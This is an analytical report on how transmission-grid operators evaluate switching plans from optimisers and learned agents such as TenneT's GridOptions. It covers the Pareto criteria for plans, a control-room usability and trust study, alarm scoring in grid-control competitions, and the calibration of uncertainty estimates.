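Operators may still have a good reason to refuse such a pair, because a plan can be secure before and after the switching but not during it. Unless both switches move at once, the grid passes through an intermediate state, and in the example the second line is even more overloaded until it opens too. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) treats the transition from one topology to the next as a separate problem.

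### Learned agents and optimisers

A learned agent does most of its computing during training, so it can then suggest an action quickly. Its suggestion may be poor if the grid has changed or the day is unlike those in its training data. An optimiser takes longer because it searches for a new plan each time, starting from the current forecast. Some optimisers can prove that no better plan exists within their model of the grid, but ToOp can't because it searches by making random changes to many plans and keeping the best ones.

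Tests of the 2022 winner show why operators might be wary of a learned agent. Its developers tested its switching plans under changed wind forecasts, either raising or lowering all wind output by 10 percent or moving 25 percent between east and west. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few made it much worse than doing nothing. Optimisers that plan for a single forecast can fail in the same way. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out that an agent can do well on benchmarks even if operators cannot audit its recommendations.

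Much of what operators say about optimisers probably applies to learned agents too, since operators would have to carry out the same kind of plan. An operator who objects to a plan because it needs too much switching would object whichever program produced it. InnOpTEM, a German research project, developed four methods with the country's four TSOs, including one based on reinforcement learning. Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *InnOpTEM* that several methods are suitable and that practical use depends on how fully they represent the technical and operational constraints. Doubts about whether a program will behave sensibly on an unusual day are more specific to learned agents.

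### "Would you switch this topology?"

The most direct evidence comes from a study for CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, interviewed experts at European TSOs. They presented topologies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints that an optimiser should respect:

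- The switching must be physically possible and keep the grid N-1 secure.
- It must relieve overloads without creating new ones.
- Voltages must stay within safe limits, and so must voltage angles, which measure how far the alternating voltages at two points are out of step. If the angle across an open switch is too large, closing it again causes a surge of power.
- The plan should need few switching actions.
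- The TSO must coordinate the change with neighbouring grids.

Asking why people refuse an action is useful because their reasons can give developers something to fix. But people who have to give a reason may offer a technical one even if they mainly dislike an unfamiliar arrangement. The study's published summary also omits the number of interviewees and refusals, so it shows which objections exist but not how common they are.

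In workshops, Donkiewicz and colleagues showed seven whole plans from their optimiser to operating staff from all four German TSOs, who considered all seven plausible at first assessment. The plans later passed a full power-flow check. However, the researchers had selected these seven, and calling a plan plausible in a workshop is a weaker commitment than ordering it. Even if the seven had been a random sample, staff could still find up to 35 percent of all the optimiser's plans implausible, at 95 percent confidence.

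The staff also stressed that some actions "may not always be worth the effort", for example because they require coordination with power-plant personnel. This objection can apply even when a plan is secure. The developers of the 2022 competition winner similarly expected operators to skip the less effective switching and use redispatch instead, so they added a setting for the balance between the two. At the midpoint, the agent used 57 percent as much switching as in its switching-only plans and 20 percent as much redispatch as in its redispatch-only plans.

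### TenneT's four criteria

TenneT scores a day's switching plan on four criteria, including effort as well as loading. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. A plan assigns a topology *g*ₜ to each hour *t* from 0 to 23. The reference topology, *g*ᵣ, has all busbar couplers closed.

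| Criterion | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst N-1 loading | maxₜ *u*(*g*ₜ, *t*) | *u* is the highest loading on any line or transformer after the worst single failure |
| Topological depth | maxₜ *d*(*g*ₜ) | *d* is the number of extra busbars created by opening couplers |
| Switching times | Σₜ₌₁²³ **1**[*g*ₜ ≠ *g*ₜ₋₁] | How often the topology changes during the day |
| Hours away from the reference | Σₜ₌₀²³ **1**[*g*ₜ ≠ *g*ᵣ] | How many hours at least one coupler is open |

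The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better on all four criteria.

Suppose a tool offers these three plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst N-1 loading | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Topological depth | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Switching times | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Hours away from the reference | 14 | 6 | 8 |

Plan B could open one coupler at 08:00 and close it at 14:00. Plan C opens two couplers at 08:00 and closes them at 16:00. Plan A opens one at 06:00 and two more at 10:00, then closes those two at 15:00 and the first at 20:00.

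One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is better on three criteria and equal on switching times. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A has the lower loading and B is better on everything else. The Pareto front is the set of plans that no other plan dominates, in this case A and B.

The operator chooses between A and B. If all flows exceed the forecast by the same percentage, B reaches its limit at about 3 percent and A at about 7.5 percent. A is therefore attractive on a day with uncertain wind. On a settled day, the extra margin may not justify two more open couplers and eight more hours in an unusual state.

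An operator could even have a good reason to choose C, because dominance covers only the four criteria. For example, B might use a coupler that staff have to operate on site, while C uses two that they can operate remotely.

Groeneveld and colleagues applied the criteria to one heavily congested day on part of TenneT's Dutch grid. With all couplers closed, the worst N-1 loading reached 144 percent. Their method found every undominated plan within its limits on depth and switching. There were almost 164 million of these plans but only 83 different sets of scores, so on average about two million plans share each set. If an operator rejects one plan because of a particular substation, another with the same scores may avoid that substation.

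Viebahn and colleagues report that TenneT's operators prefer to keep all couplers closed if feasible. On that day, every plan that kept loading below 100 percent departed from this reference topology at every hour. The operators would have had to give up their preference completely, use another remedy such as redispatch, or accept an N-1 overload. One plan reduced loading to about 80 percent, but it needed a depth of three and five switching times.

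The same study shows how much the search method affects what an operator sees. An evolutionary search, which improves plans through random changes and recombination, found no plan below 100 percent within its 30-minute limit. An operator who saw only its results could have wrongly concluded that switching wouldn't solve the problem.

### Habit, or knowledge the model lacks?

An operator who rejects a plan with excellent scores may be clinging to habit or may know something the software doesn't. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, list 14 constraints on switching and find that German optimisation software can include only four of them directly. For the others, the rules may be too complex or the data may be missing. These are some of the 14:

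| Constraint | What could go wrong | Can the optimiser include it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Current and voltage limits | Equipment overheats, or voltage leaves its safe range | Yes |
| Limits in neighbouring and lower-voltage grids | The overload moves to another company's lines | Yes |
| Short-circuit current | Fault currents leave the range that the equipment can handle | No |
| Stability | The grid fails to settle after a disturbance | No |
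| Equipment wear | Switches age faster or fail | No |
| Order of switching | A state between two secure topologies is insecure | No |
| Restoration after a blackout | The usual restart procedure no longer fits the grid | No |
| Effort to check and carry out the plan | Staff run out of time | No |

#### Voltage

Optimisers usually search with a simplified calculation, the DC approximation, which ignores voltage differences. A full AC calculation is more accurate but much slower. When Westerbeck and colleagues checked ToOp's candidates for one grid with a full calculation, only 16.9 percent passed. About a quarter failed because they worsened overloads or increased the number of critical lines. Many others failed because the calculation found no solution, which the researchers suspect often indicated voltage collapse.

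Operators would therefore be right to distrust most of the candidates if they saw them unchecked. ToOp removes the ones that fail before operators see them, so they have less reason to reject the remaining plans over voltage.

#### Short-circuit current and protection

When a fault occurs, protection devices have to detect it and breakers have to interrupt the current. Both depend on the size of the current, which changes when an operator splits a busbar. A plan that keeps all loadings within limits can therefore still prevent the protection from working properly. ToOp does not check short-circuit currents, which is the clearest case of knowledge that the software lacks. Groeneveld and colleagues warn that a loading below 100 percent does not show whether the protection will work or the grid will remain stable.

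#### Equipment wear

Han and colleagues note that circuit breakers often withstand tens of thousands of operations. If an operator carried out plan A every day, each coupler would open once and close once daily, or 730 operations a year. At that rate, a breaker that withstands 20,000 operations would last about 27 years. Wear is therefore a weak reason to reject a single plan that uses only circuit breakers. But each operation carries a small risk of a failure or a mistake, so operators still have reason to avoid switching that achieves little.

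#### Neighbouring grids

Software can account for a neighbour's limits if it has the data. Lichtinghagen and colleagues still call for operators to check plans extensively, including whether a plan pushes power into lower-voltage grids. An operator may also know that a neighbouring control room is already dealing with an outage.

#### Simplicity

Some operator preferences that look like habit are reasonable given the size of forecast errors. On one of ToOp's test grids, the best plan lowered the total overload from 2,637 to 905 MW with two splits and two disconnections. Another plan reached 918 MW with two disconnections and no splits. The 13 MW difference barely exceeds a typical forecast error, so the researchers expect operators to prefer the simpler plan. Gardner and colleagues cut 76 switching actions to 10 in their case study, while the optimiser's score worsened by only 0.2 percent.

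#### Familiarity

Operators' habits can reflect technical knowledge. According to Gardner and colleagues, TSOs meet limits on short-circuit current and restoration mainly by keeping to a default topology that has worked well for many years. Leaving that topology means checking all of these limits again. An operator may therefore be right to want a good reason for leaving it, even if they can't fully explain why it is the default.

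Some refusals must be only habit, but the published evidence doesn't show how many. It would help to ask the CIGRE question twice, first when operators see the plan and again after engineers have shown that it passes every known check. Operators who still refused would be either following habit or relying on something nobody has written down.

### How much are operators missing?

German planners already achieve most of the improvement that one optimiser found. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* (Preuschoff, Fester and colleagues, 2024) applied the optimiser to real planning data. In its examples, optimised switching improved the optimiser's score for congestion management by up to 50.7 percent. The switching that planners had actually scheduled a day ahead improved the score by roughly 35 percent, about 70 percent of the optimiser's gain, and took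 much less effort to carry out.

When the researchers also forced the optimiser to keep each topology for a minimum time, its plans became more practical but did worse than the planners' own. This is strong evidence against the idea that German planners ignore switching out of habit, though it comes only from example cases. The other 30 percent may not all be attainable, because the method included only some of the constraints on real switching.

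These results seem to conflict with Viebahn and colleagues' claim that switching is largely unexploited. At TenneT, relatively simple plans from GridOptions often lowered the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, and the tool's plans were significantly better than the ones operators often considered.

Both findings could be right. German law requires TSOs to prioritise measures such as switching over redispatch, so planners there have plenty of practice with switching. The TenneT tool covers part of the 110 kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the flows, which makes past experience less useful. Operators there may have more to gain from an unfamiliar plan, but they have less experience to judge it by.

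Donkiewicz and colleagues' optimiser reduced simulated redispatch on 71 past days in Germany by about 7 percent compared with no optimised switching. They did not compare this result with what the TSOs had actually done, because the TSOs had newer forecasts during the day and had to respect constraints missing from the model.

### Time to check

Planners have little time to examine an unfamiliar topology. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, the manual search for switching actions takes about 45 minutes in the German planning process, while Belgian operators try to finish in under 30. ToOp is therefore designed to deliver its plans within 15 minutes, and loading the grid data takes about seven of those minutes.

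That leaves about 30 minutes for review in Germany and at most 15 in Belgium. If checking one plan for short-circuit current and stability took 10 minutes, German planners could check three plans and Belgian planners only one, however many the tool proposed. If software cut the check to two minutes, German planners could check 15 plans and Belgian planners seven.

Donkiewicz and colleagues argue that there are so many possible topologies that operators find it hard to check all the constraints, and so to trust a new topology, in the short time they have to approve it. One of their plans opened two couplers to split a substation into three parts instead of the usual two. This lowered the loadings of the two most overloaded lines from 132 and 130 percent to 107 and 110 percent, and cut the calculated redispatch cost by about 20 percent.

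The voltage difference across the open couplers reached 14.2 kilovolts after a failure, just under the study's limit of 15. The project still required an operator to assess the plan, because the model left out some constraints. A tool that could check those constraints in minutes would give the operator a better reason to accept such a plan.

The link between checking speed and trust is plausible, but the evidence for it is developers' experience with the German TSOs, not a measurement of trust. Faster checks also wouldn't persuade an operator who thinks the plan is too much work. And if the software does all the checking, operators may stop looking for problems that its checks don't cover.

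TSOs can also do the slow checks before operators are under time pressure. TenneT first deployed GridOptions with a fixed shortlist of plans, because operators have to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it and a new set every day could overwhelm them. The developers intended to update the list about once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, reports a similar practice at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. When market participants request a topology change, MISO studies it first and makes it only if real-time conditions allow it to do so safely.

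Checking in advance works best for recurring congestion. When weather and outages combine in a way nobody has seen before, the shortlist may contain nothing suitable, and the operator will have to judge a new plan in the time left.

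## How did TenneT's operators judge the recommender in their control room?

TenneT's senior operators found the GridOptions recommender easy to use but had only moderate trust in AI decision support, according to a 2025 evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues. The evaluation included all of the recommender's users but did not test whether GridOptions led operators to better decisions.

GridOptions came out of TenneT's Control Room of the Future programme, which develops tools that TenneT cannot buy. Customers in some regions were already being refused new connections because of congestion, and maintenance regularly had to wait. The first version covers nine substations in the 110 kilovolt grid. It helps operators check each evening whether the grid will be secure the next day, so the developers could allow it about an hour to compute.

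### From thousands of topologies to a few dozen plans

A GridOptions plan sets the topology for each hour of the day. The 2024 paper on the tool's design, also by Viebahn and colleagues, describes how the software produces them.

The recommender first lists the possible arrangements of the nine substations with at most three busbar couplers open. It discards those that leave a busbar with fewer than two lines or transformers, and those in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. Tens of thousands can remain. In a later dataset from TenneT's grid, Groeneveld and colleagues had between 19,590 and 39,180 arrangements to choose from in each hour.

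The software then calculates the loadings for each topology and hour, both with everything in service and after each single failure. With 20,000 topologies, 24 hours and 50 possible failures, that makes 24 million failure cases. To handle this many, the software uses the simplified DC calculation and avoids solving the whole grid again for each failure. If a line carrying 100 MW fails and 30 percent of its flow moves to a neighbouring line, the software adds 30 MW to the neighbour's flow.

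The developers call the next step "Tetris selection". It considers only topologies that keep the grid within its limits, and favours those that do so for many hours in a row. For example, if one topology works from midnight to 14:00, a second from 10:00 to 20:00, a third from 18:00 to midnight and a fourth from 12:00 to 16:00, the software picks the first because it lasts longest. It then adds the second and third to cover the hours with the fewest selected topologies, and stops once every hour has enough choices. This suits operators who want little switching, but the software may never select the short fourth topology, even if it lowers the loading most.

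To plan the whole day, the software treats each topology in each hour as a place on a map, and each move to the next hour as a road. The road's length is a weighted sum of the loading, the amount of switching and the other criteria. The software then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route, to choose the day's plan.

Suppose a plan covers three hours and starts with all couplers closed. Keeping them closed has hourly loading costs of 1, 6 and 1, because the second hour is congested. Splitting a busbar gives a loading cost of 2 in every hour, but each switch adds its own cost.

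| Plan | Loading cost | Switches | Total if a switch costs 0.5 | Total if a switch costs 2 | Total if a switch costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all couplers closed | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Split for the second hour only | 4 | 2 | **5** | 8 | 12 |
| Split from the second hour onwards | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | **7** | 9 |

Each plan is the best under one of the three penalties for switching. GridOptions has no data on which penalty an operator has in mind, so it draws many random sets of weights and keeps several of the best plans for each set. It also adds plans that use a single topology all day.

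This search can miss good compromises. If the last plan had a loading cost of 7 instead of 5, it would not have the lowest total cost at any switching cost, but an operator might prefer it to the other two. Keeping several plans for each set of weights makes such misses less likely but not impossible.

Groeneveld and colleagues have since developed an exact method. It treats consecutive hours with the same topology as one block and checks every way of dividing the day into blocks, up to a maximum number of switches. For one congested day this took less than three minutes, not counting the time needed to calculate the loadings. They did not compare its plans with those from GridOptions, so it is still unclear how many good options TenneT's operators don't see.

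The random search also produces far more plans than anyone could read. GridOptions groups them by the substations they switch, usually into four or five groups. From each group it takes the best plan on each criterion, the best on average and a few with very little switching. This leaves 20 to 30 plans that differ in the substations they switch as well as in their scores. PowerFactory, the commercial simulation software TenneT already uses in its operations, then checks these plans with a full AC calculation.

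### The operators' screen

The dashboard shows each plan as a set of rows, with one column per hour. The rows give the highest loading with everything in service, the highest loading after a single failure, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark the hours when a value exceeds a warning threshold.

In Viebahn and colleagues' published example, keeping all couplers closed would have left many hours without N-1 security. Another plan switched two substations in the morning and removed the overload in all but one hour.

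Operators can then open the detailed loadings for an hour, or a drawing of each substation in the same style as their main control software. The design also marks equipment that nobody can switch remotely. TenneT's operators had asked for these features, which seem to have spared them the kind of translation that the engineer testing ACAT had to do with its bus numbers.

### Is GridOptions machine learning?

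Nothing in the published method is learned from data; each step is a calculation, filter or search that follows rules written by the developers. Its input power forecasts could come from machine-learning models, but the design paper doesn't specify whether they do. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed up the tool. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate the plans from their exact method, so it could propose switching almost in real time.

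TenneT's researchers call GridOptions "AI-based", but they use the term broadly enough to include optimisation. The questionnaire behind the trust score asked about AI decision support tools in general, while the tool in front of the operators was an optimiser. If TenneT added a learned model, the tool could make new kinds of mistakes, for example on days unlike its training data, and the 2025 score would be a poor guide to how operators would react.

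The first version in the control room did even less. Each day it only recalculated the loadings for a fixed shortlist of plans, while the search for plans ran separately on data from past days.

Viebahn and colleagues don't say whether the shortlist was still fixed at the time of the evaluation. If it was, the operators were probably judging plans they had already discussed with the developers. That would fit the recordings, in which some operators skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. We could then learn little from the evaluation about how operators would judge a plan they had never seen.

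### What the eight operators did

All eight senior operators filled in the trust questionnaire and did a guided walkthrough of 11 small tasks, one operator at a time. For each task, the researchers noted whether the operator failed, succeeded with help or succeeded alone.

Three of the operators then solved a few broader tasks in their own way and rated workload and usability. The researchers had picked two whose walkthroughs were excellent and one whose walkthrough was weaker, to check whether familiarity with the tool made a difference.

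| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed the walkthrough without help. Two others had a question only about the last tasks, which involved the substation drawings. The remaining two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. If a task completed with help counts as half a success, a score of 90 means operators needed help in about 18 of 88 attempts.

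This is a good result for a new tool, but a walkthrough mainly tests whether people can find the right table or button, not whether they can tell a good plan from a poor one.

The three operators gave the tool high usability ratings on every positive statement except that it was "well integrated", which they rated 3 or 4 out of 5. The average score implies that they deducted ten points in total before conversion to a 100-point scale, four or five of them on this statement.

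In the standard questionnaire, the statement is about how well a system's own functions fit together, but the operators may also have been thinking of how well GridOptions fits with their other tools. Koster lists nine kinds of tools in the control room, from alarms to weather forecasts, and counted six screens per operator. The developers had warned in 2024 that adding separate screens and tools could overload operators.

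On the trust questionnaire, the eight operators reported little familiarity with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them. They were positive about AI's potential to support their work, although Viebahn and colleagues describe them as a rather conservative group. They differed in how much transparency they needed. Their unfamiliarity with AI is unsurprising, since Koster says that many operators in the 110 kilovolt control room started out in field work and that TenneT trains them internally.

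### Why was trust lower than usability?

Only three operators rated the usability of GridOptions, while all eight answered the trust questions, which were mostly about AI tools in general. The usability and trust scores therefore don't show that operators liked GridOptions but didn't quite trust it.

The researchers also measured trust only once, so it is unclear whether using GridOptions raised or lowered it. They consider it an open question whether the tool can build trust among people who start with little.

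The published standard deviations can't be used to judge how far the operators agreed. The trust score of 69.2 has a standard deviation of 2.0, which would suggest close agreement, although the operators clearly differed on transparency. The standard deviation reported for task success is 6.1, but four of the eight scores were perfect and the average was 90, so it would have to be at least 10. Some of the standard deviations may therefore be on a different scale from the averages.

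Moderate trust may also have been appropriate. The 2024 version did not score plans on voltage or on whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, and the developers listed both as possible extensions. An operator who trusted the recommender completely might have skipped those checks.

### A workload of zero

An average workload of exactly 0 means all three operators gave the most favourable rating on every dimension, including mental demand and time pressure. That is believable for a short session with a familiar tool, and more so because operators are meant to use GridOptions for planning, not during an emergency.

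But planning a real day should take some mental effort. An operator deciding whether to split two substations tomorrow must consider maintenance crews, neighbouring grids and the chance that the forecast is wrong. If the tasks took no effort, they probably didn't require a difficult decision. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that a more stressful situation could give different results, and they expect that people with less trust would want to check the tool more.

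They also point out that the operators made too few mistakes to show how well they could recover from one. The tests included no poor advice, which matters even more because the tool is so easy to use. An operator who finds it effortless and always sees good plans has little reason to check them.

### Who did the research?

Two of the five researchers worked for TenneT. One of them, Jan Viebahn, was also first author of the design paper, a co-author of the study by Groeneveld and colleagues, and the company mentor for Koster's thesis. All the published evidence on GridOptions described here therefore comes from people connected with its development.

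The operators weren't independent, since they had taken part throughout the tool's development and were rating their own company's product. This probably encouraged generous ratings, especially with only one operator in each session. But they weren't simply being polite, because they gave lower marks for integration and neutral answers about relying on AI.

An evaluation by outsiders would be more convincing. The article omits the tasks and questionnaires for lack of space, but the researchers offer to share them on request.

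### How often do operators carry out its plans?

Neither the two papers by Viebahn and colleagues nor Koster's thesis reports how often operators opened GridOptions or carried out one of its plans. The design paper mentions that the proposed plans reduce line loading by 10 to 20 percent, but it doesn't link these reductions to switching that operators actually ordered. The developers intended to publish a separate analysis of many congested days, and they listed checking plans afterwards against real-time data as a future improvement.

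The only direct observations of daily work come from the two half-shifts Koster observed. Operators consulted GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement, but he described the tool as at an early stage of development. The forecast had missed the overload in his main case, so the fact that the senior operator managed without the tool is not evidence of distrust. New forecasts arrived only every one to three hours, which made any tool based on them less useful in an emergency.

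Other TSOs seem to be at a similar or earlier stage. NESO interviewed nine TSOs and six software suppliers, and found that 13 TSOs had partly developed topology optimisation tools in operation. Usually a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators, and the screens are poorly suited to control rooms. Operators use GridOptions themselves, which is unusual, so its high usability score is an achievement. NESO also reports that operators don't mind AI if it helps them with their tasks. That agrees with the positive answers at TenneT, though it comes from interviews with companies, not a survey of operators.

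If TenneT does publish usage figures, they will need careful interpretation. Suppose GridOptions shows congestion on 100 evenings and operators choose one of its plans on 50 of them. By the next morning, 20 of those plans are no longer needed because the forecast has improved, and operators carry out 24 of the other 30. They have carried out 80 percent of the chosen plans that were still needed, but because this is only 24 percent of the congested days, the lower figure could be mistaken for distrust. TenneT would also have to find out why operators chose no plan on the other 50 evenings, since they may have had a better remedy or may never have opened the tool.

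## Can an assistant tell operators when not to rely on it?

In simulations, assistants have predicted some of their own failures, but they missed others and raised many false alarms. TenneT's recommender, GridOptions, doesn't seem to offer such warnings yet. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote that it still needed uncertainty quantification, meaning estimates of how wrong its results could be, before operators could trust it adequately.

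### An alarm budget

In 2021, RTE added an alarm task to its competition series, Learning to Run a Power Network (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). While operating a simulated grid, each agent had to send an alarm when it had little confidence in its own actions and identify which of three areas the trouble would start in. The 24 test scenarios each lasted a week. An "opponent" program disconnected a line about once a day, at times the agents couldn't predict. An agent failed a scenario if any customers lost power.

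To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget, which represented the operator's limited attention. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in quick succession, but only about three every two days in the long run.

An alarm was valid only if it came more than 10 minutes and less than an hour before the failure. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would not be specific enough. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal.

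An agent scored 100 for surviving a scenario and −200 for failing without a valid alarm. If it failed after a valid alarm, it scored:

100 × [1 − ((35 − *m*) ÷ 25)²] × *a*

Here *m* is the warning time in minutes, and *a* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. (The formula in the paper has no square, but the published scores fit only with one.) An alarm raised 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area earned 56 points. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the grid's operating cost made up the rest.

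| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms that named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Average alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The figures for the right area were calculated from the individual scores. Guessing among three areas would have been right about three times in nine, so there is no sign that the agents could predict where the trouble would start. The winner did send an alarm for the three failures it missed, but only 10 minutes ahead.

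The winner's runs totaled about 130 simulated days, which implies roughly 80 alarms for eight failures. Some of the alarms that weren't followed by a failure may have marked a real danger that the agent then averted, but an operator would have had to look into all of them.

Marot and colleagues also found that failures are harder to predict for a more capable agent. They tested a simple alarm rule, which also simulated line losses, on two agents that both failed in all 24 scenarios. The rule gave valid alarms for 21 failures of an agent that never acted, but for only 13 failures of one that searched for remedies. A passive agent fails for obvious reasons, such as an overload after a line is lost, but an active one resolves many of those overloads, so alarms based on the same signs are often false.

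### The trust model and its missing operator

The rules came from a three-part model of trust based on Charles Green's "Trust Equation". Reliability means that the agent acts consistently in similar situations and recognises its limits. Credibility comes from being open about its reasons, which is why agents had to name an area. Intimacy is the familiarity that grows over a long working relationship. In the model, a relevant warning increases intimacy, a needless one reduces it, and a failure without warning reduces it a lot. Marot and colleagues judged the top two agents good on reliability but weak on credibility and intimacy, and concluded that they were not yet trustworthy enough.

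No real operators took part in this scoring. It represented the operator only as an attention budget, which fell by the same amount whether an alarm was right or wrong. Nobody responded to the alarms, so they couldn't prevent failures. The competition therefore measured how well agents predicted their own failures, and it is still an assumption that people would trust them more as a result.

### Later competitions and assistants

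The 2023 competition asked for something closer to N-1 security. Agents had to raise an alert for a line if they expected to be unable to cope with losing it. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the points for each line the opponent disconnected:

| | Agent survives the next hour | Agent fails within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| No alert beforehand | +1 | −10 |
| Alert beforehand | −1 | +2 |

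If *p* is the chance of failure, an alert scores 3*p* − 1 on average and silence scores 1 − 11*p*, so an alert is better whenever *p* is above one in seven. An agent that sent an alert in every such case would send some that were needless about six times out of seven. The scoring rules also ignored alerts for lines that the opponent never disconnected, though a real operator would have to read those too.

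The software company Artelys won the competition because of its agent's warnings. Its white paper, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), reports an alert score of 61.1 for the company's agent and 49.0 for the runner-up. The runner-up was slightly better at operating the grid and clearly better at using renewable energy.

A separate program can also learn to predict when an agent will fail. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) trained such programs on about 40,000 failures of three agents on a simulated grid. The best one correctly predicted survival or failure in 87 percent of cases. Its predictions were much less certain 25 minutes before a failure, when the average predicted probability of survival was still 38 percent.

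About 60 percent of the two switching agents' failures belonged to a group in which the agent had changed many substations, compared with 10 percent of the failures of an agent that did nothing. How far the grid has moved from its usual topology may therefore be a simple warning sign that operators could check themselves.

Bessa lists failure prediction and uncertainty modelling among the "alarm functions" of AI4REALNET's AINETUS software. In the project's congestion use case, as *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* describes it, the assistant shows its confidence and the predicted effect with each recommendation. A confidence figure helps only if the operator looks at it, whereas an alarm interrupts the operator's work, so false alarms are more of a nuisance than low confidence figures.

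### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an assistant would fail in 2 percent of one-hour periods. Its alarm detects 80 percent of these failures and also goes off in 5 percent of the other periods. Over 10,000 hours, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant would fail | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Assistant would cope | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

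Only 160 of the 650 alarms are real, or about one in four. False alarms outnumber real ones because they can occur in 49 times as many periods.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of failure from 2 to 25 percent, while silence lowers it to 0.4 percent. But an operator on shift sees only a few alarms at a time. There is a 43 percent chance that the first three are all false, and a 24 percent chance that the first five are. An operator who sees only false alarms could reasonably conclude that the alarm doesn't work.

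If each alarm takes 10 minutes to check, operators spend about 40 minutes for every real one they find. That is a good use of time if it prevents a blackout, but not if the operator is already dealing with two overloads. If operators checked only one alarm in four because only one in four is real, they would catch 40 of the 200 failures, and the alarm's effective detection rate would fall from 80 to 20 percent. This example is hypothetical, since none of these competitions or simulations measured how operators respond to false alarms.

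Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting more failures. If the alarm detected every failure, 29 percent of alarms would be real. If it still detected 80 percent of failures but went off in only 1 percent of periods without one, 62 percent of alarms would be real.

The rarity of failures also affects how to interpret the 87 percent accuracy that Lehna and colleagues report, because half of their cases were failures. If the program were equally accurate for both outcomes and only 2 percent of cases were failures, about one in eight of its failure warnings would be correct. The share of correct warnings could be higher, because their cases without failures came from moments when the grid was heavily loaded, and quieter hours should be easier to classify.

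### When does "90 percent sure" mean 90 percent?

Confidence figures, like forecast ranges, need to be calibrated. Of 100 switching plans marked as 90 percent likely to work, about 90 should work. A calibrated version of the alarm above would show a 25 percent chance of failure, so operators would expect three hours without a failure for every hour with one.

Calibration alone doesn't make a risk estimate useful. If failures occurred in 2 percent of hours, an assistant that showed a 2 percent risk every hour would be perfectly calibrated, but operators couldn't tell from it which hours were dangerous.

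High confidence is also hard to verify. If an assistant marks 50 plans as 98 percent certain, about one should fail. Even if the true failure rate were three times as high, there would be a 19 percent chance of seeing at most one failure. Developers can test thousands of simulated cases instead, but the confidence figures may then be calibrated only for the simulator.

### Uncertain weather and unfamiliar grids

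An assistant's prediction can be uncertain because it depends on something random, such as how strongly the wind will blow. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when planned maintenance puts the grid in a state that the training data didn't cover. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), researchers created such states by disconnecting lines that were always in service in the training data.

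One way to separate the two is to train several models and compare their answers. Suppose three models predict the loading of a line, each with a standard deviation for its own uncertainty:

| | Changeable wind, familiar grid | Settled wind, unfamiliar grid |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% ± 8 | 80% ± 2 |
| Model 2 | 90% ± 8 | 95% ± 2 |
| Model 3 | 90% ± 8 | 110% ± 2 |
| Average variance within the models | 64 | 4 |
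| Variance between the models | 0 | 150 |

In the first case, all the models predict that the loading could vary, so the operator can plan for a margin. In the second, each model gives a confident prediction, but the predictions conflict. A wider margin around any one of them would help little, so the operator should run a full simulation or work without the assistant. If the assistant showed only one model's prediction, the second case would look safer than the first.

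Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, used this approach for an agent that controls a simulated local grid. When set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar situations, the best version also flagged 5.8 percent of familiar ones. If 2 percent of situations were unfamiliar, only about one flag in four would be right, as in the alarm example.

A simpler method that estimated how unusual each situation was did almost as well, with 5.9 percent. But disagreement between models was much better at identifying situations that would harm the agent's performance. Its rank correlation with performance loss was 0.61, compared with −0.17 for the simpler method.

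Zhang's agent hands control to a slower optimiser when the models disagree too much. With a cautious threshold, it did so in 76 percent of test episodes, which removed 94 percent of the extra limit violations in critical cases. An optimiser can take over that often, but an assistant that handed three out of four problems back to an operator would be little help. That share should be lower on ordinary days.

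### A guarantee that unusual grids break

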